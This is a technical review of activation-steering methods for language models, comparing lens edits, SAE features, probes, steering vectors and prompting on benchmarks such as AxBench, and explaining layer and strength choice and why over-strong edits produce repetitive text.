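### Checking the coherence judge

To check the judge, people rated 100 outputs from each model without knowing the judge's scores or which method had produced each output. The team also counted errors with LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker.

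| Model that wrote the text | Judge and human raters | Judge and number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | −0.96 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.80 | −0.85 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | −0.78 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.71 | −0.86 |

These are Pearson correlations, where 1 or −1 means that one measure is an exact linear function of the other. A good judge's coherence scores should correlate negatively with error counts, since texts with more errors should be less coherent. The grammar checker cannot measure whether a text answers the prompt, so the human ratings are the more relevant test.

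Some of the paper's $r^2$ values don't match its correlations. For GPT-2 small and the human raters, the correlation is 0.71, which gives an $r^2$ of 0.50, but the paper reports 0.67. At least one of these figures must come from a different calculation or different data.

High correlations are also easier to reach when the texts range from fluent prose to a single repeated word. A judge can reliably separate these extremes but still miss smaller differences. The main result depends on these smaller differences because it includes only texts whose coherence score is within one point of the average for unedited text.

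### What Bhalla and colleagues found

Success rates rose with edit size and then levelled off. The two lenses generally succeeded most often at any given edit distance, except that ReFT-r1 beat the logit lens on Gemma 2. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits to reach reasonable success rates.

Reconstruction error distorts this comparison. On Gemma 2, it lengthens logit-lens edits more than SAE edits and does not affect probes or steering vectors. The error therefore put the logit lens at a disadvantage and cannot explain why it outperformed those methods. On GPT-2 small, the SAE's error is too large to allow a comparison at small edit distances.

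For someone who wants usable text, the trade-off between success and coherence matters more than the length of the edit. When coherence stayed within one point of that of unedited text, logit lens edits succeeded about 50% of the time and tuned lens edits about 60%. The other methods, except ReFT-r1, had much worse trade-offs. The difference between the two lenses is hard to interpret because there are no tuned-lens results for Gemma 2.

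Prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the edits. It also failed sometimes because the text hadn't reached the topic after 30 tokens, but its success rate approaches 100% as the texts get longer.

### Does the test favour the lenses?

The test checks whether the topic word appears, and a lens edit raises the score of exactly that word. A steering vector for "coffee" might instead produce a paragraph about baristas and espresso, which would fail the test if it never contained the word "coffee".

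In one of the printed examples, a logit-lens edit for "San Francisco" at a high strength made Gemma 2 complete "A book on art history that I found fascinating is" with "Francisco Goya". The edit apparently promoted the word "Francisco" rather than the city as a topic.

This objection makes the lenses' lead over SAEs, probes and steering vectors less impressive, but the scoring does not guarantee a win for the lenses. ReFT-r1, which learned its directions from examples of concepts, beat the logit lens under the same scoring. Some evidence also suggests that promoting the right words helps when the scoring doesn't count words. When Arad and colleagues selected SAE features that promote their own logit-lens tokens, the scores from a language-model judge rose too, though such a judge may score a response higher for mentioning the word.

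An easy way to test the objection would be to mask the topic word in the existing texts and have a judge decide whether each one is about the topic. If the lenses still led, their lead would not be an artefact of the word search. Either way, they lead only on simple topics, since no edit worked consistently for religious, gendered or French language.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested many more concepts and used a judge instead of a word search. They took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features and steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards them while the models answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept ($C$), responding to the instruction ($I$) and being fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

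$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with full marks for concept and fluency and 1 point for relevance scores 1.5. A perfect answer that never expresses the concept scores 0.

Prompting scored 0.894 on average over two layers of each model, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1, 0.239 for difference-in-means steering vectors, 0.165 for SAEs and 0.098 for linear probes. The benchmark used a language model to write the steering prompt for each concept, which probably makes the prompting baseline stronger than a fixed instruction would be.

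AxBench does not include lens edits, so it can't show whether they are better than SAEs. ReFT-r1 beat the logit lens on Gemma 2 in experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, but scored well below prompting on AxBench. So a logit-lens edit would probably also score below prompting on AxBench, especially as many of AxBench's concepts are phrases with no token of their own.

The concepts come from SAE labels, so every concept has a corresponding SAE feature. This should help SAEs, which makes their low score more surprising. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that these concepts are often very specific and not organised by domain or level of detail. It adds that AxBench samples its prompts instead of designing them to test particular concepts.

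The judge also makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026, *Steering LLMs?*) found that it gave a concept score of 0 to some texts that fully matched the target concept. In a small trial, students scored some texts higher than the judge did, though without a clear bias towards any method. In a larger study by Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*), 23 people rated 296 texts and ranked the methods in the same order as the judge. AxBench's rankings are therefore more trustworthy than its scores for single texts.

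### Are mislabelled features to blame?

Bhalla and colleagues attribute the weak results of SAEs mainly to noisy labels, but some of the features they used also matched the topics poorly. For "yoga" on Gemma 2 they used a feature labelled "instructions related to yoga poses and their benefits", and for "football" they used one about football and baseball. Editing with the football feature could make the model write about baseball, which would count as a failure even though the label was accurate. Part of the problem may therefore be that the SAE had no feature for the exact topic.

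AxBench tested whether bad labels were the main problem. Wu and colleagues also chose the SAE feature that best distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it, regardless of its label. This barely changed the scores on Gemma 2 9B, which suggests that a feature can detect a concept well without making the model write about it. The score went from 0.191 to 0.186 at layer 20 and from 0.140 to 0.143 at layer 31.

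The output-score filter of Arad and colleagues, which selects features by what they promote, raised the score. At layer 20, the filtered features scored close to ReFT-r1 but only about half as high as prompting, and at layer 31 they beat ReFT-r1. But each feature in AxBench stands for one concept, so dropping features also drops concepts. The filtered average covers only the concepts that passed, while the scores for the other methods cover all 500. The filter doesn't help a researcher who needs a concept it removed.

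Jørgensen and Hansen gave the features new labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and matched each tag to features that were active in posts with that tag and inactive in others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches and tuned the strength separately for each. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA (which trains a small addition to the model's weights) had on AxBench, but prompting was still better.

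Better labels seem to explain part of this improvement. Removing the output-score step made only a modest difference, and SAEs scored nearly as high as prompting on the concept part of the score. But prompting's score also rose with the new labels, perhaps because tags such as "baseball" are easier to understand than many SAE labels. The procedure also starts from features that match some tag well, while an editor usually starts from a concept and needs a feature for it. The results therefore show that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for a given topic.

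### Are spurious correlations to blame?

Bhalla and colleagues suspect that probes and steering vectors pick up spurious correlations. For example, if the sentences about coffee were also more cheerful than the others, the resulting direction would partly represent cheerfulness. All their probes classified the training and test sentences with 100% accuracy. This shows that the two groups were easy to separate, but not that the probes relied on the topic.

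Xenos and colleagues tested how much damage such a correlation can do. They took ten AxBench concepts and sorted the instructions into five subject areas. One training set had a natural mix of subjects, while a second set of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from one subject. They then computed each concept's steering vector by subtracting the average activation across all concepts from the average activation for that concept.

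| Steering vector | Training data | AxBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | natural mix | 0.565 |
| Difference of averages | one dominant subject | 0.306 |
| Same, with the subject's direction removed | one dominant subject | 0.583 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | one dominant subject | 0.543 |

The dominant subject cut the score by 46%. The resulting vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction of that subject, so it mostly pushed the model towards that subject instead of the target concept. Deleting this direction restored the score, which is strong evidence that the subject caused the damage. The deletion requires labels for the subject, but Contrastive Covariance Steering, which Xenos and colleagues propose, does not. This method keeps the directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts, and its score fell by only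 12%.

Spurious correlations can ruin a steering vector, but the experiment that showed this used an extreme imbalance. Bhalla and colleagues built their data from contrasting pairs, which should cancel many shared features, but they did not measure how much imbalance remained.

Bad data can't fully explain why probes steer poorly, either. In AxBench, probes scored less than half as high as differences of means, although both methods learned from the same examples. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detecting a concept is seldom the best one for changing it, so a probe might steer badly even if it were trained on perfectly balanced sentences.

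### Edits that imitate a prompt

By 2026, some trained edits scored higher than prompting on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, based their edits on how a prompt changes hidden states. They had a model write a response with a steering prompt, then ran the same response through the model without that prompt. The prompt's effect is the difference between the two runs' hidden states at each token.

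This effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas most steering methods add the same vector everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained an edit whose size depends on the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, v .$$

The direction $v$ sets what the edit adds, and the learned $w$ and $b$ determine how much it adds at each token. The most successful version, A-PSR, edits every layer and learns to reproduce the hidden states that the prompt would produce.

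The table compares AxBench scores for edits trained or selected for layer 20 concepts. HyperSteer is a separate network that generates a steering vector from a description of the concept.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE | 0.151 | 0.191 |

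A-PSR leads because it expresses the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. A logit-lens edit also varies in size from token to token, because it depends on the highest word score, but it isn't limited to places where the topic fits. The learned gate could scale a lens vector too, though Heyman and Vandeputte did not try this.

Edits had mixed results on instructions about format and language. Two of the four models followed instructions more often with their best edit than with prompting, but Gemma 2 9B followed them only 71.9% of the time with its best edit, against 85.7% with prompting. Combining an edit with a prompt worked better than either alone. On the small Phi-3-mini, adding a single-layer edit to the prompt raised accuracy from 72.5% to 89.8%, while coherence fell slightly, from 84.6 to 82.2 out of 100.

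### Counting side effects

An edit can get a higher AxBench score than a prompt even when its answer is less relevant, because the harmonic mean lowers the score much more for a missing concept than for a partial loss of relevance. For example, a prompt that produces a relevant, fluent answer without the concept scores 0, while an edit that produces a fluent answer expressing the concept but only partly answering the question scores 1.5.

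Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured these losses separately. They used their benchmark, SteerScope, to compare 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Besides concept expression and fluency, it tests knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Some of the results for the 2B model, on 50 concepts, show each method's gains and losses relative to the unsteered model. Each score runs from 0 to 2.

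| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Prompting beat HyperSteer, ReFT-r1 and the difference of means on all three measures. HyperSteer had slightly outperformed prompting on AxBench, which used different concepts and training examples. A-PSR's outputs expressed the concept more strongly than prompting's, but lost more than four times as much relevance.

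Yang and colleagues averaged eleven kinds of side effect into one measure of damage. On either model, any activation edit that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more damage by this measure. The average gives each side effect equal weight, so a user who cares mainly about strong expression might still prefer A-PSR. Users can also adjust the strength of an edit, while the prompting baseline gives only one level of expression.

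Prompting also kept more of its benefit than the edits did when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. On the 2B model, it kept all of its improvement in the overall score, compared with 92% for A-PSR, 66% for ReFT-r1 and 46% for the difference of means. The edited answers usually still expressed the concept in the new language, but with most of the edits they were less relevant than in English.

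### Where steering beats prompting

The ranking changes when the target is a trait rather than a topic. Xenos and colleagues compared their training-free steering method with prompting by a short instruction on three models. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting did better on AxBench, but steering did better on the other three tests.

| Test on Gemma 2 9B | No steering | Prompting | Contrastive Covariance Steering |
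|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| Truthful and informative answers (0–100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 92.2 |
| Personality traits (0–100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 82.4 |
| Emotions (0–100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 89.4 |

Instructing the model to be truthful lowered the score below that of the unsteered model. A model can easily mention a topic on request, including the simple topics that suit lens edits. An instruction may work less well for a trait that has to show throughout an answer.

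The comparison somewhat favours steering, because Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering strength and other settings separately for each concept but used a simple instruction for prompting. A prompt tuned with the same effort might have narrowed the gap.

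## Choosing the layer and the strength

A researcher has to choose the layer and the strength of an edit together, because a strength that does nothing at one layer can ruin the text at another. The multiplier $\alpha$ used so far is a poor guide, since hidden states vary in length from layer to layer and from model to model. Xenos and colleagues therefore express the strength as a fraction of the length of the hidden state at each token:

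$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.2$, the edit is a fifth as long as the state it changes, in any layer or model. The formula also works for a lens edit, with the word's lens vector or its whitened version as $v$. The strength then no longer depends on the highest word score, whose zero point is arbitrary.

### A procedure

1. Decide how to measure success and coherence, and set some prompts aside for a final check.
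2. Choose candidate layers. To insert a single word, take most of them from the last third of the model. To change a tone or a task, include early and middle layers.
3. At each layer, generate texts at strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Do the same with a random direction, to see what a disturbance of that size does by itself.
4. At each layer, keep the smallest strength that reaches the desired success rate while coherence stays close to that of unedited text.
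5. Compare the layers at these strengths, pick the one with the most coherent text, and repeat the sweep there in smaller steps. Then test the result on the prompts set aside in step 1.

Xenos and colleagues used the same range of strengths but chose among them by a different rule. For personality traits and emotions, they took the strength with the greatest effect among those that kept fluency and relevance above 85 out of 100. This rule suits someone who wants to express a trait as strongly as possible while keeping the text fluent and relevant. The smallest successful edit suits someone who wants a word to appear with little other change. They also chose the strength by its score without cross-validation, which probably makes their results slightly optimistic. The final check in step 5 avoids this problem.

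The strength of a lens edit needs to be adjusted in small steps. In Bhalla and colleagues' "yoga" examples on Gemma 2, a logit-lens edit produced a fluent sentence at an edit distance of 0.6 and mostly repetition at 0.7. Both distances include an average reconstruction error of about 0.52. Without that error, the deliberate part of the edit grew from roughly 0.30 to 0.47, so the usable range is wider than it looks but still narrow.

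A full search over eleven strengths and all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would require generating about 600,000 texts for one method, using the ten topics and 210 prompts of Bhalla and colleagues.

### The layer sweep in GPT-2

Bhalla and colleagues ran such a sweep over every layer of GPT-2 small. They used only the topics "beauty", "coffee" and "dogs", because some layers had no SAE features for the others. At a fixed $\alpha$, both lenses succeeded far more often in late layers than in early ones. Steering vectors improved modestly with depth, while SAEs and probes worked about equally well at every layer except the first and last.

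When the team raised $\alpha$ considerably, the lenses and steering vectors also began to work in earlier layers. Eventually, nearly every text at every layer contained the topic word, though the prose was not necessarily usable.

Late layers have an advantage partly because few layers remain to alter the edit and the hidden state is already close to its output format. The hidden state's norm also tends to grow with depth, which dilutes an early edit. If the norm grows tenfold between the edited layer and the last one, an edit with half the norm of the original state will have only about 5% of the final state's norm, unless later layers amplify it.

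Edits made with the same $\alpha$ also vary in size. The rule sets the chosen word's score to a multiple of the highest score, which is probably larger relative to the length of the state in late layers, where the state points more clearly towards particular words. The same $\alpha$ would then make a larger relative change there. Bhalla and colleagues note that the edit distance varied across layers, so their sweep does not separate the effect of depth from the effect of edit size.

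The gap closes at high strength because residual connections carry the added vector forward, so a large enough edit still dominates the final state after every later layer has added its own update. Zahedi and colleagues' results in Gemma 3 4B fit this explanation. They added vectors as long as the hidden state, and the logit-lens versions worked from about layer 7 of 34.

### Using the lens to predict where steering works

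A lens reading costs much less than a sweep. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether it can replace one. The measure, called linear accuracy, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens's top token at a layer is the correct next token:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_v \big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\Big].$$

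Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $t_i$ is the correct token for prompt $i$, and the bracket is 1 when the lens is right and 0 otherwise. One run of the model per prompt gives the measure for every layer. Billa estimates this takes about 30 times less compute than trying each layer of a 32-layer model.

Billa compared layers using five sets of 348 to 831 prompts, one each on arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes and analogies. In each set, one answer was the target, such as "November" for sequences. The steering vector was the average hidden state on prompts with that answer minus the average on the other prompts. Billa added the vector to the hidden states on the other prompts and measured how much the target's probability rose.

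Steering usually worked better at layers with higher linear accuracy. The rank correlation between linear accuracy and steering success across layers ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, depending on the set and model. Both rise with depth, which accounts for part of the correlation. With layer number held constant, the pooled correlation in Gemma 2 2B was 0.51.

The table shows how well each method chose a layer in Gemma 2 2B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 25. A value of 100% means the steering effect at the chosen layer equalled that of the best layer.

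| Prompts | Logit lens's choice | Tuned lens's choice | Always layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| Analogies | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Word changes | over 99% | 88% | over 99% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% | 92% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% | 79% |

Choosing the layer with the logit lens worked well for four of the five sets. For geography, this method gave layer 25, the last one, but with that layer excluded, it gave the best one. Always steering at layer 24 also worked well, so the measure improves on a simple rule by less than the correlations suggest. Choosing with the tuned lens usually gave a worse layer, sometimes because the answer was readable a few layers before steering became effective.

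The last layer can also serve as a check on the code, because the logit lens there is the model's own output step and must reproduce the model's output. In Billa's experiment, however, the lens was right on 28% of geography prompts at layer 25, Gemma's last, while the model was right on 60%. Billa attributes similar drops in Qwen and Pythia to a normalisation mismatch, and suggests that Gemma's last layer represents information differently. Neither explanation should apply where the lens and the output step are the same. The code may have normalised the state twice, or used the state from before the last layer. Anyone who uses a lens to choose layers should first confirm that its last-layer reading matches the model's output.

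Billa also compared linear accuracy with probes trained to detect the target answer. The probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so their accuracy was little help in choosing where to steer. At the layer where the probe for "November" was most accurate, the steering effect was about 1% of the best available.

### Which concepts can be steered

Billa built 25 concept families to predict which concepts would respond to steering. Each family had two answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", "hot" and "cold", or "even" and "odd". The original five sets differed in their number of answers and in their wording, which hid any relationship. The new families used consistent templates and had roughly equal numbers of prompts for each answer. Most contained 176 prompts, and every answer was a single token. One family was unusable because of how the models split its answers into tokens.

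Across the remaining families, the highest linear accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. The tests used Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Linear accuracy in the smaller Qwen model predicted the steering results of Llama 3.1 8B almost as well (0.85), so a researcher could screen concepts on a small model first. Billa advises against steering with a difference of averages if linear accuracy stays below 0.05 at every layer, and considers steering promising above 0.1.

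Much of the correlation in the smaller models comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with a linear accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three models. In Gemma, steering raised the target's probability by 15 percentage points for "solid" and "liquid", which had a linear accuracy of 0.21, but by only 4 points for "plant" and "animal", which had a linear accuracy of 0.49. Linear accuracy is therefore more useful for ruling out concepts than for ranking the rest.

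Billa explains the result by treating the model's readout as roughly linear. Adding a vector $d$ to the state would then add the word scores of $d$ to those of the state, so steering would work when the target word scores high in $d$. This explanation leaves out the later layers, but in three models the target's score in $d$ did correlate with the steering effect, at 0.73 to 0.84. Some of the agreement arises simply because both measures depend on the probability of one word in one position. If the model would not normally complete a template with "ancient" or "modern", the lens will not show those words, and steering may not make the model produce them either.

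Billa tested steering on full sentences by pushing prompts about London towards "Paris". Steering at layer 22 made Gemma 2 2B complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at the middle layer, where linear accuracy was zero, left the text unchanged. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model showed the same pattern.

### Function vectors

A function vector makes a model carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, instead of producing one fixed answer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found that several function vectors worked even where the logit lens could not read the answer. Nadaf had expected them to fail in those cases.

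Nadaf tested twelve tasks, including antonyms, country capitals, plurals and first letters, on the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". The function vector was the average last-token state on 15 inputs with worked examples minus the average on 15 inputs without them. Nadaf added it to the last token's state at different layers, with multipliers from 0.5 to 5, and kept the best result. Steering counted as successful if the model gave the right answer more than 10% of the time. The lens was tested on the same prompts without steering, and it counted as successful if the answer's first token ranked in the top ten more than 10% of the time at the best layer.

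| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens reads the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not read the answer | 10 | 1 |

The table counts all 72 combinations of task and model. The largest gaps between steering and the lens were on first letters in the chat version of Llama (96% accuracy for steering, 4.7% for the lens) and on country capitals in the base version (88% and 5.6%). Nadaf also states that steering was at least as accurate as the lens for every task and model, but the three cases in the upper right of the table contradict this.

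Nadaf repeated the readings with a simplified tuned lens to check whether the original lens had misread the format of earlier layers. The simplified lens closed only one of 14 gaps, though the main table lists ten, and the paper does not clearly explain the difference. This lens can scale and shift each number in the hidden state, but it cannot mix numbers the way the full matrix of Belrose and colleagues can. It was also trained to reproduce the final hidden state, so it was unlikely to show an answer that the unsteered model was not about to give. The check is therefore weak evidence about whether the answer was present in some other form. A small neural network trained on the states recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, after Nadaf allowed for what it could learn from shuffled labels.

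The scoring may also partly explain the ten cases. The lens was scored on whether it gave the answer's first token immediately, while the steered model usually had five tokens to produce the answer. In the base version of Llama, the lens read capitals best at the last layer, where it should match the model's output. Its rate there was 5.6%, which is surprisingly low for a model of this size completing "The capital of France is". The rate stayed below 8% even after successful steering. If the reading after steering included the last layer, the model must have written the capital after some other token, or in a form the scoring did not recognise, such as with a leading space. Billa had to correct a similar fault for digits in Mistral.

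The results on depth do not depend on these ten cases. For past tenses in the chat version of Llama, both methods succeeded, but the vector worked best at layer 14 on average, while the lens could not read the answers until layer 24. Choosing the layer by linear accuracy would therefore have given one much later than the best. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because Nadaf also says that the best steering layers overlap with those found by copying hidden states between runs, which were layers 24–32 in this model.

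### Steering before the word appears

There is a smaller gap of the same kind for emotions in an omni-modal model, which accepts text, sound and images. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector for each emotion from the difference between the model's average states on emotional and neutral inputs. They added it at each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, generated 16,800 texts, and used a separate classifier to rate the emotion in each.

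Steering worked best at layer 19 overall, though the peak was at layer 18 or 20 depending on the strength. It had almost no effect in the first few and last few layers. Wang and colleagues then used the logit lens to follow the words for joy, sadness and anger on prompts that called for these emotions. Up to layer 22, the word's typical rank was in the tens of thousands. It entered the top 50 at layer 23, four layers after the best layer for steering.

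Their explanation is that steering works while the emotion is already present in the state but the model has not yet settled on a word. Layer 27 fits this account, since a probe read the emotion best there but steering had no more effect than a random vector. It is also the last layer, so no attention remains to carry the edit to later positions, and the vector can only shift the scores of the next word. Writing can be sad or joyful without using the words "sadness" or "joy", so the rank of one word is a rough sign of when an emotion reaches the output.

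The paper's headline figure, a 26-fold advantage over layer 27, compares an edit at four layers with an edit at one. Editing layer 18 alone was about seven times as effective as editing layer 27, but their confidence intervals overlapped in that test of 30 prompts. The full sweep is better evidence that middle-to-late layers work best in this model.

Wang and colleagues found the best layer at 48% to 74% of the model's depth in all three models they tested. They call this range an architectural invariant, but three models are too few to support that claim. In one of them, MiniCPM-o-4.5, steering towards joy at four layers had almost no effect.

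### How the type of edit affects the best layer

The studies disagree less once the thing being steered is taken into account.

| Study | What the edit should produce | Where it works best | Can the lens read it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues | one word, anywhere in the text | late layers, at fixed strength | not tested |
| Billa | one word, immediately | layers 22–24 of 0–25 in Gemma 2 2B | usually |
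| Wang and colleagues | an emotional tone | about layer 19 of 0–27 | not yet |
| Nadaf | a different answer for each input | often early or middle layers | usually not yet |

Billa and Nadaf used some of the same prompts, which asked for the opposite of a word. In Billa's experiment, the vector had to produce "thin" every time, which a vector can do directly at the output by raising the score of "thin". In Nadaf's experiment, a single vector had to turn "hot" into "cold" and "big" into "small". A fixed vector added just before the output shifts the word scores in much the same way for every prompt, so it cannot select the right opposite for each. It has to be added early enough for later layers to work out the answer. Emotional tone lies between the two cases, since many different words can express it.

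Late layers are the natural place to start for lens edits that target a single word, because these edits are similar to Billa's experiments. This is an inference, since Billa steered with differences between averages, not lens vectors.

Billa, however, expects steering with a difference of averages to fail wherever a concept is present but cannot be read with the logit lens. This is too broad, because the emotion vectors and function vectors were also differences of averages and worked at such layers. Strength may explain another part of the disagreement, since Billa apparently added each vector at its original length, whereas Nadaf tried multiples of up to five. Early lens edits in GPT-2 began to work at higher strengths, so trying a range of strengths at the middle layer might also have turned London into Paris.

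### Inspecting a steering vector with a lens

A lens can also translate a steering vector into words. The researcher treats the vector $v$ as a hidden state, computes $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(v)$, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The lowest-scoring tokens are also worth reading, since they are the tokens the vector suppresses most.

Such a list can show that a vector is badly built. Xenos and colleagues inspected vectors for programming with dates in Qwen3-8B. The plain difference of averages gave words for "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while their method gave pieces of code such as "=datetime" and ".strftime". In Billa's experiments, the token "odd" ranked below 13,000th in Gemma's vocabulary for the odd-number vector, which fits that vector's negligible effect on the output.

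But Xenos and colleagues caution that these lists do not measure how token probabilities change during generation. The projection skips the remaining layers, which may change the vector. The lists also don't reflect the edit's strength, because multiplying a vector by ten leaves the words in the same order. Even when the edit is made after the last layer, its effect depends on the state it is added to. Adding 3 to a word's logit multiplies its odds by about 20, which raises a probability of 10% to 69%, but a probability of 0.001% to only 0.02%.

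A function vector's top tokens can be a misleading guide to its effect. Some of the vectors Nadaf tested were more than 90% accurate, yet their top 50 tokens included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman" and almost no correct answers. The top tokens for Llama's first-letter vector were mostly single letters, but not the right ones for particular words. We would expect this if the vector sets the task and later layers work out the answer. Nadaf warns that a safety monitor based on such token lists could miss this kind of intervention.

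The list is close to circular for a logit-lens vector, because the researcher chose the vector to raise a certain word's score. To measure the effect, the researcher has to run the model on the same prompts with and without the edit and compare the output probabilities.

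## Why edited text becomes repetitive or incoherent

When an edit is too strong, the model usually repeats a word or phrase until the text ends. Bhalla and colleagues give examples of this for every editing method they tested. A logit-lens edit for "yoga" produced a plausible sentence about yoga retreats in Costa Rica at an edit distance of 0.6. At 0.7, Gemma 2 wrote that its favourite song was "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" and then repeated "Yoga" over and over as the artist's name.

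| Method and model | Usable example: edit distance (coherence) | Failed example: edit distance (coherence) | Repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, Gemma 2 | 0.6 (7) | 0.7 (3) | "Yoga" |
| Tuned lens, Llama 2 | 0.4 (4) | 0.5 (2) | "oga" |
| ReFT-r1, Gemma 2 | 0.3 (8) | 0.5 (5) | "in the midst of the forest" |
| SAE, Gemma 2 | 0.9 (6) | 1.2 (5) | "a sequence that is" |
| Steering vector, Gemma 2 | 0.6 (5) | 1.3 (5) | "initially" |
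| Probe, Gemma 2 | 0.7 (5) | 1.1 (4) | "the one and only" |

The two examples in each row come from different prompts. Bhalla and colleagues drew the usable examples at random from successful, fairly coherent texts, and the failed ones from texts at the highest strength they tried. The table therefore shows what failure looks like, but not the exact strength at which it begins. It also shows a weakness in the coherence judge, which gave a score of 5 both to a readable passage about practising yoga and to a sentence that ends in a string of "initially".

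For "yoga", only the two lens edits made the model repeat the topic word or a piece of it. The contrast is less clear for other topics. A steering vector for "San Francisco" made the model repeat "Francisco", and an SAE edit for "coffee" made it repeat "coffee is always fresh" several times. But a probe for "coffee" produced a row of 1s, and a steering vector produced repeated formatting tags. Lens edits made the model repeat the topic in all the printed examples, while the other methods did so only sometimes.

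### The same push at every position

A sensible text about yoga contains the word at a few positions, but these edits raise its score at every position. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved what happens to the output as such an edit grows. Suppose a researcher adds $\alpha v$ to the hidden state. Each later layer normalises its input before computing an update, so the updates stay limited in size however large $\alpha$ becomes, and $\alpha v$ eventually outweighs everything else in the final state. The last normalisation then removes the length and leaves only the direction:

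$$z(\alpha) \;\to\; W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(v) \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty .$$

The right-hand side is the logit lens applied to the edit vector itself, so it no longer depends on the prompt or the text generated so far. If the vector is the same at every position, the model's probabilities are the same at every step. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, then repeats one token forever.

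This limit could also explain which words the methods repeat. A logit-lens edit moves the state in a direction chosen to score highly for "yoga", so "yoga" is normally the top token in the limit. The top token of a steering vector can be almost anything, perhaps "initially". Applying the logit lens to the steering vector would test this explanation.

Before the limit, most words gain probability and then lose it again. If each unit of strength adds $s_u$ to the score of token $u$, its probability changes according to

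$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_u = s_u - \sum_w p_w s_w .$$

As the edit strength $\alpha$ increases, a token becomes more likely only while its $s_u$ exceeds the average $s_u$ of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average rises with $\alpha$, so it exceeds the $s_u$ of one token after another. For example, suppose "the", "retreat" and "yoga" start with scores of 4, 1 and −1, and the edit adds 0, 1.5 and 2 per unit of strength.

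| Strength | "the" | "retreat" | "yoga" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 54.7% | 33.1% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 95.3% |

At a strength of 3 the model can still write about a yoga retreat. At 10 it has little choice but to write "yoga".

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this rise and fall in eleven models, using difference-of-means vectors for concepts such as joy and evil. At high strengths, a few tokens dominated the output, usually words related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. Sometimes a full stop or a dash dominated instead, and the text degenerated. They did not test lens vectors, but the proof applies to any fixed vector in a transformer of this kind.

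Bhalla and colleagues set the chosen word's score to $\alpha$ times the highest score, which does little to stop the word from taking over the text. If $\alpha = 100$ and the highest score is 20, the edit tries to raise the score of a word at 5 by 1,995. If the word already leads with 20, the edit still tries to raise its score by 1,980, so it pushes almost as hard when the model is about to write the word anyway.

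### Repetition that reinforces itself

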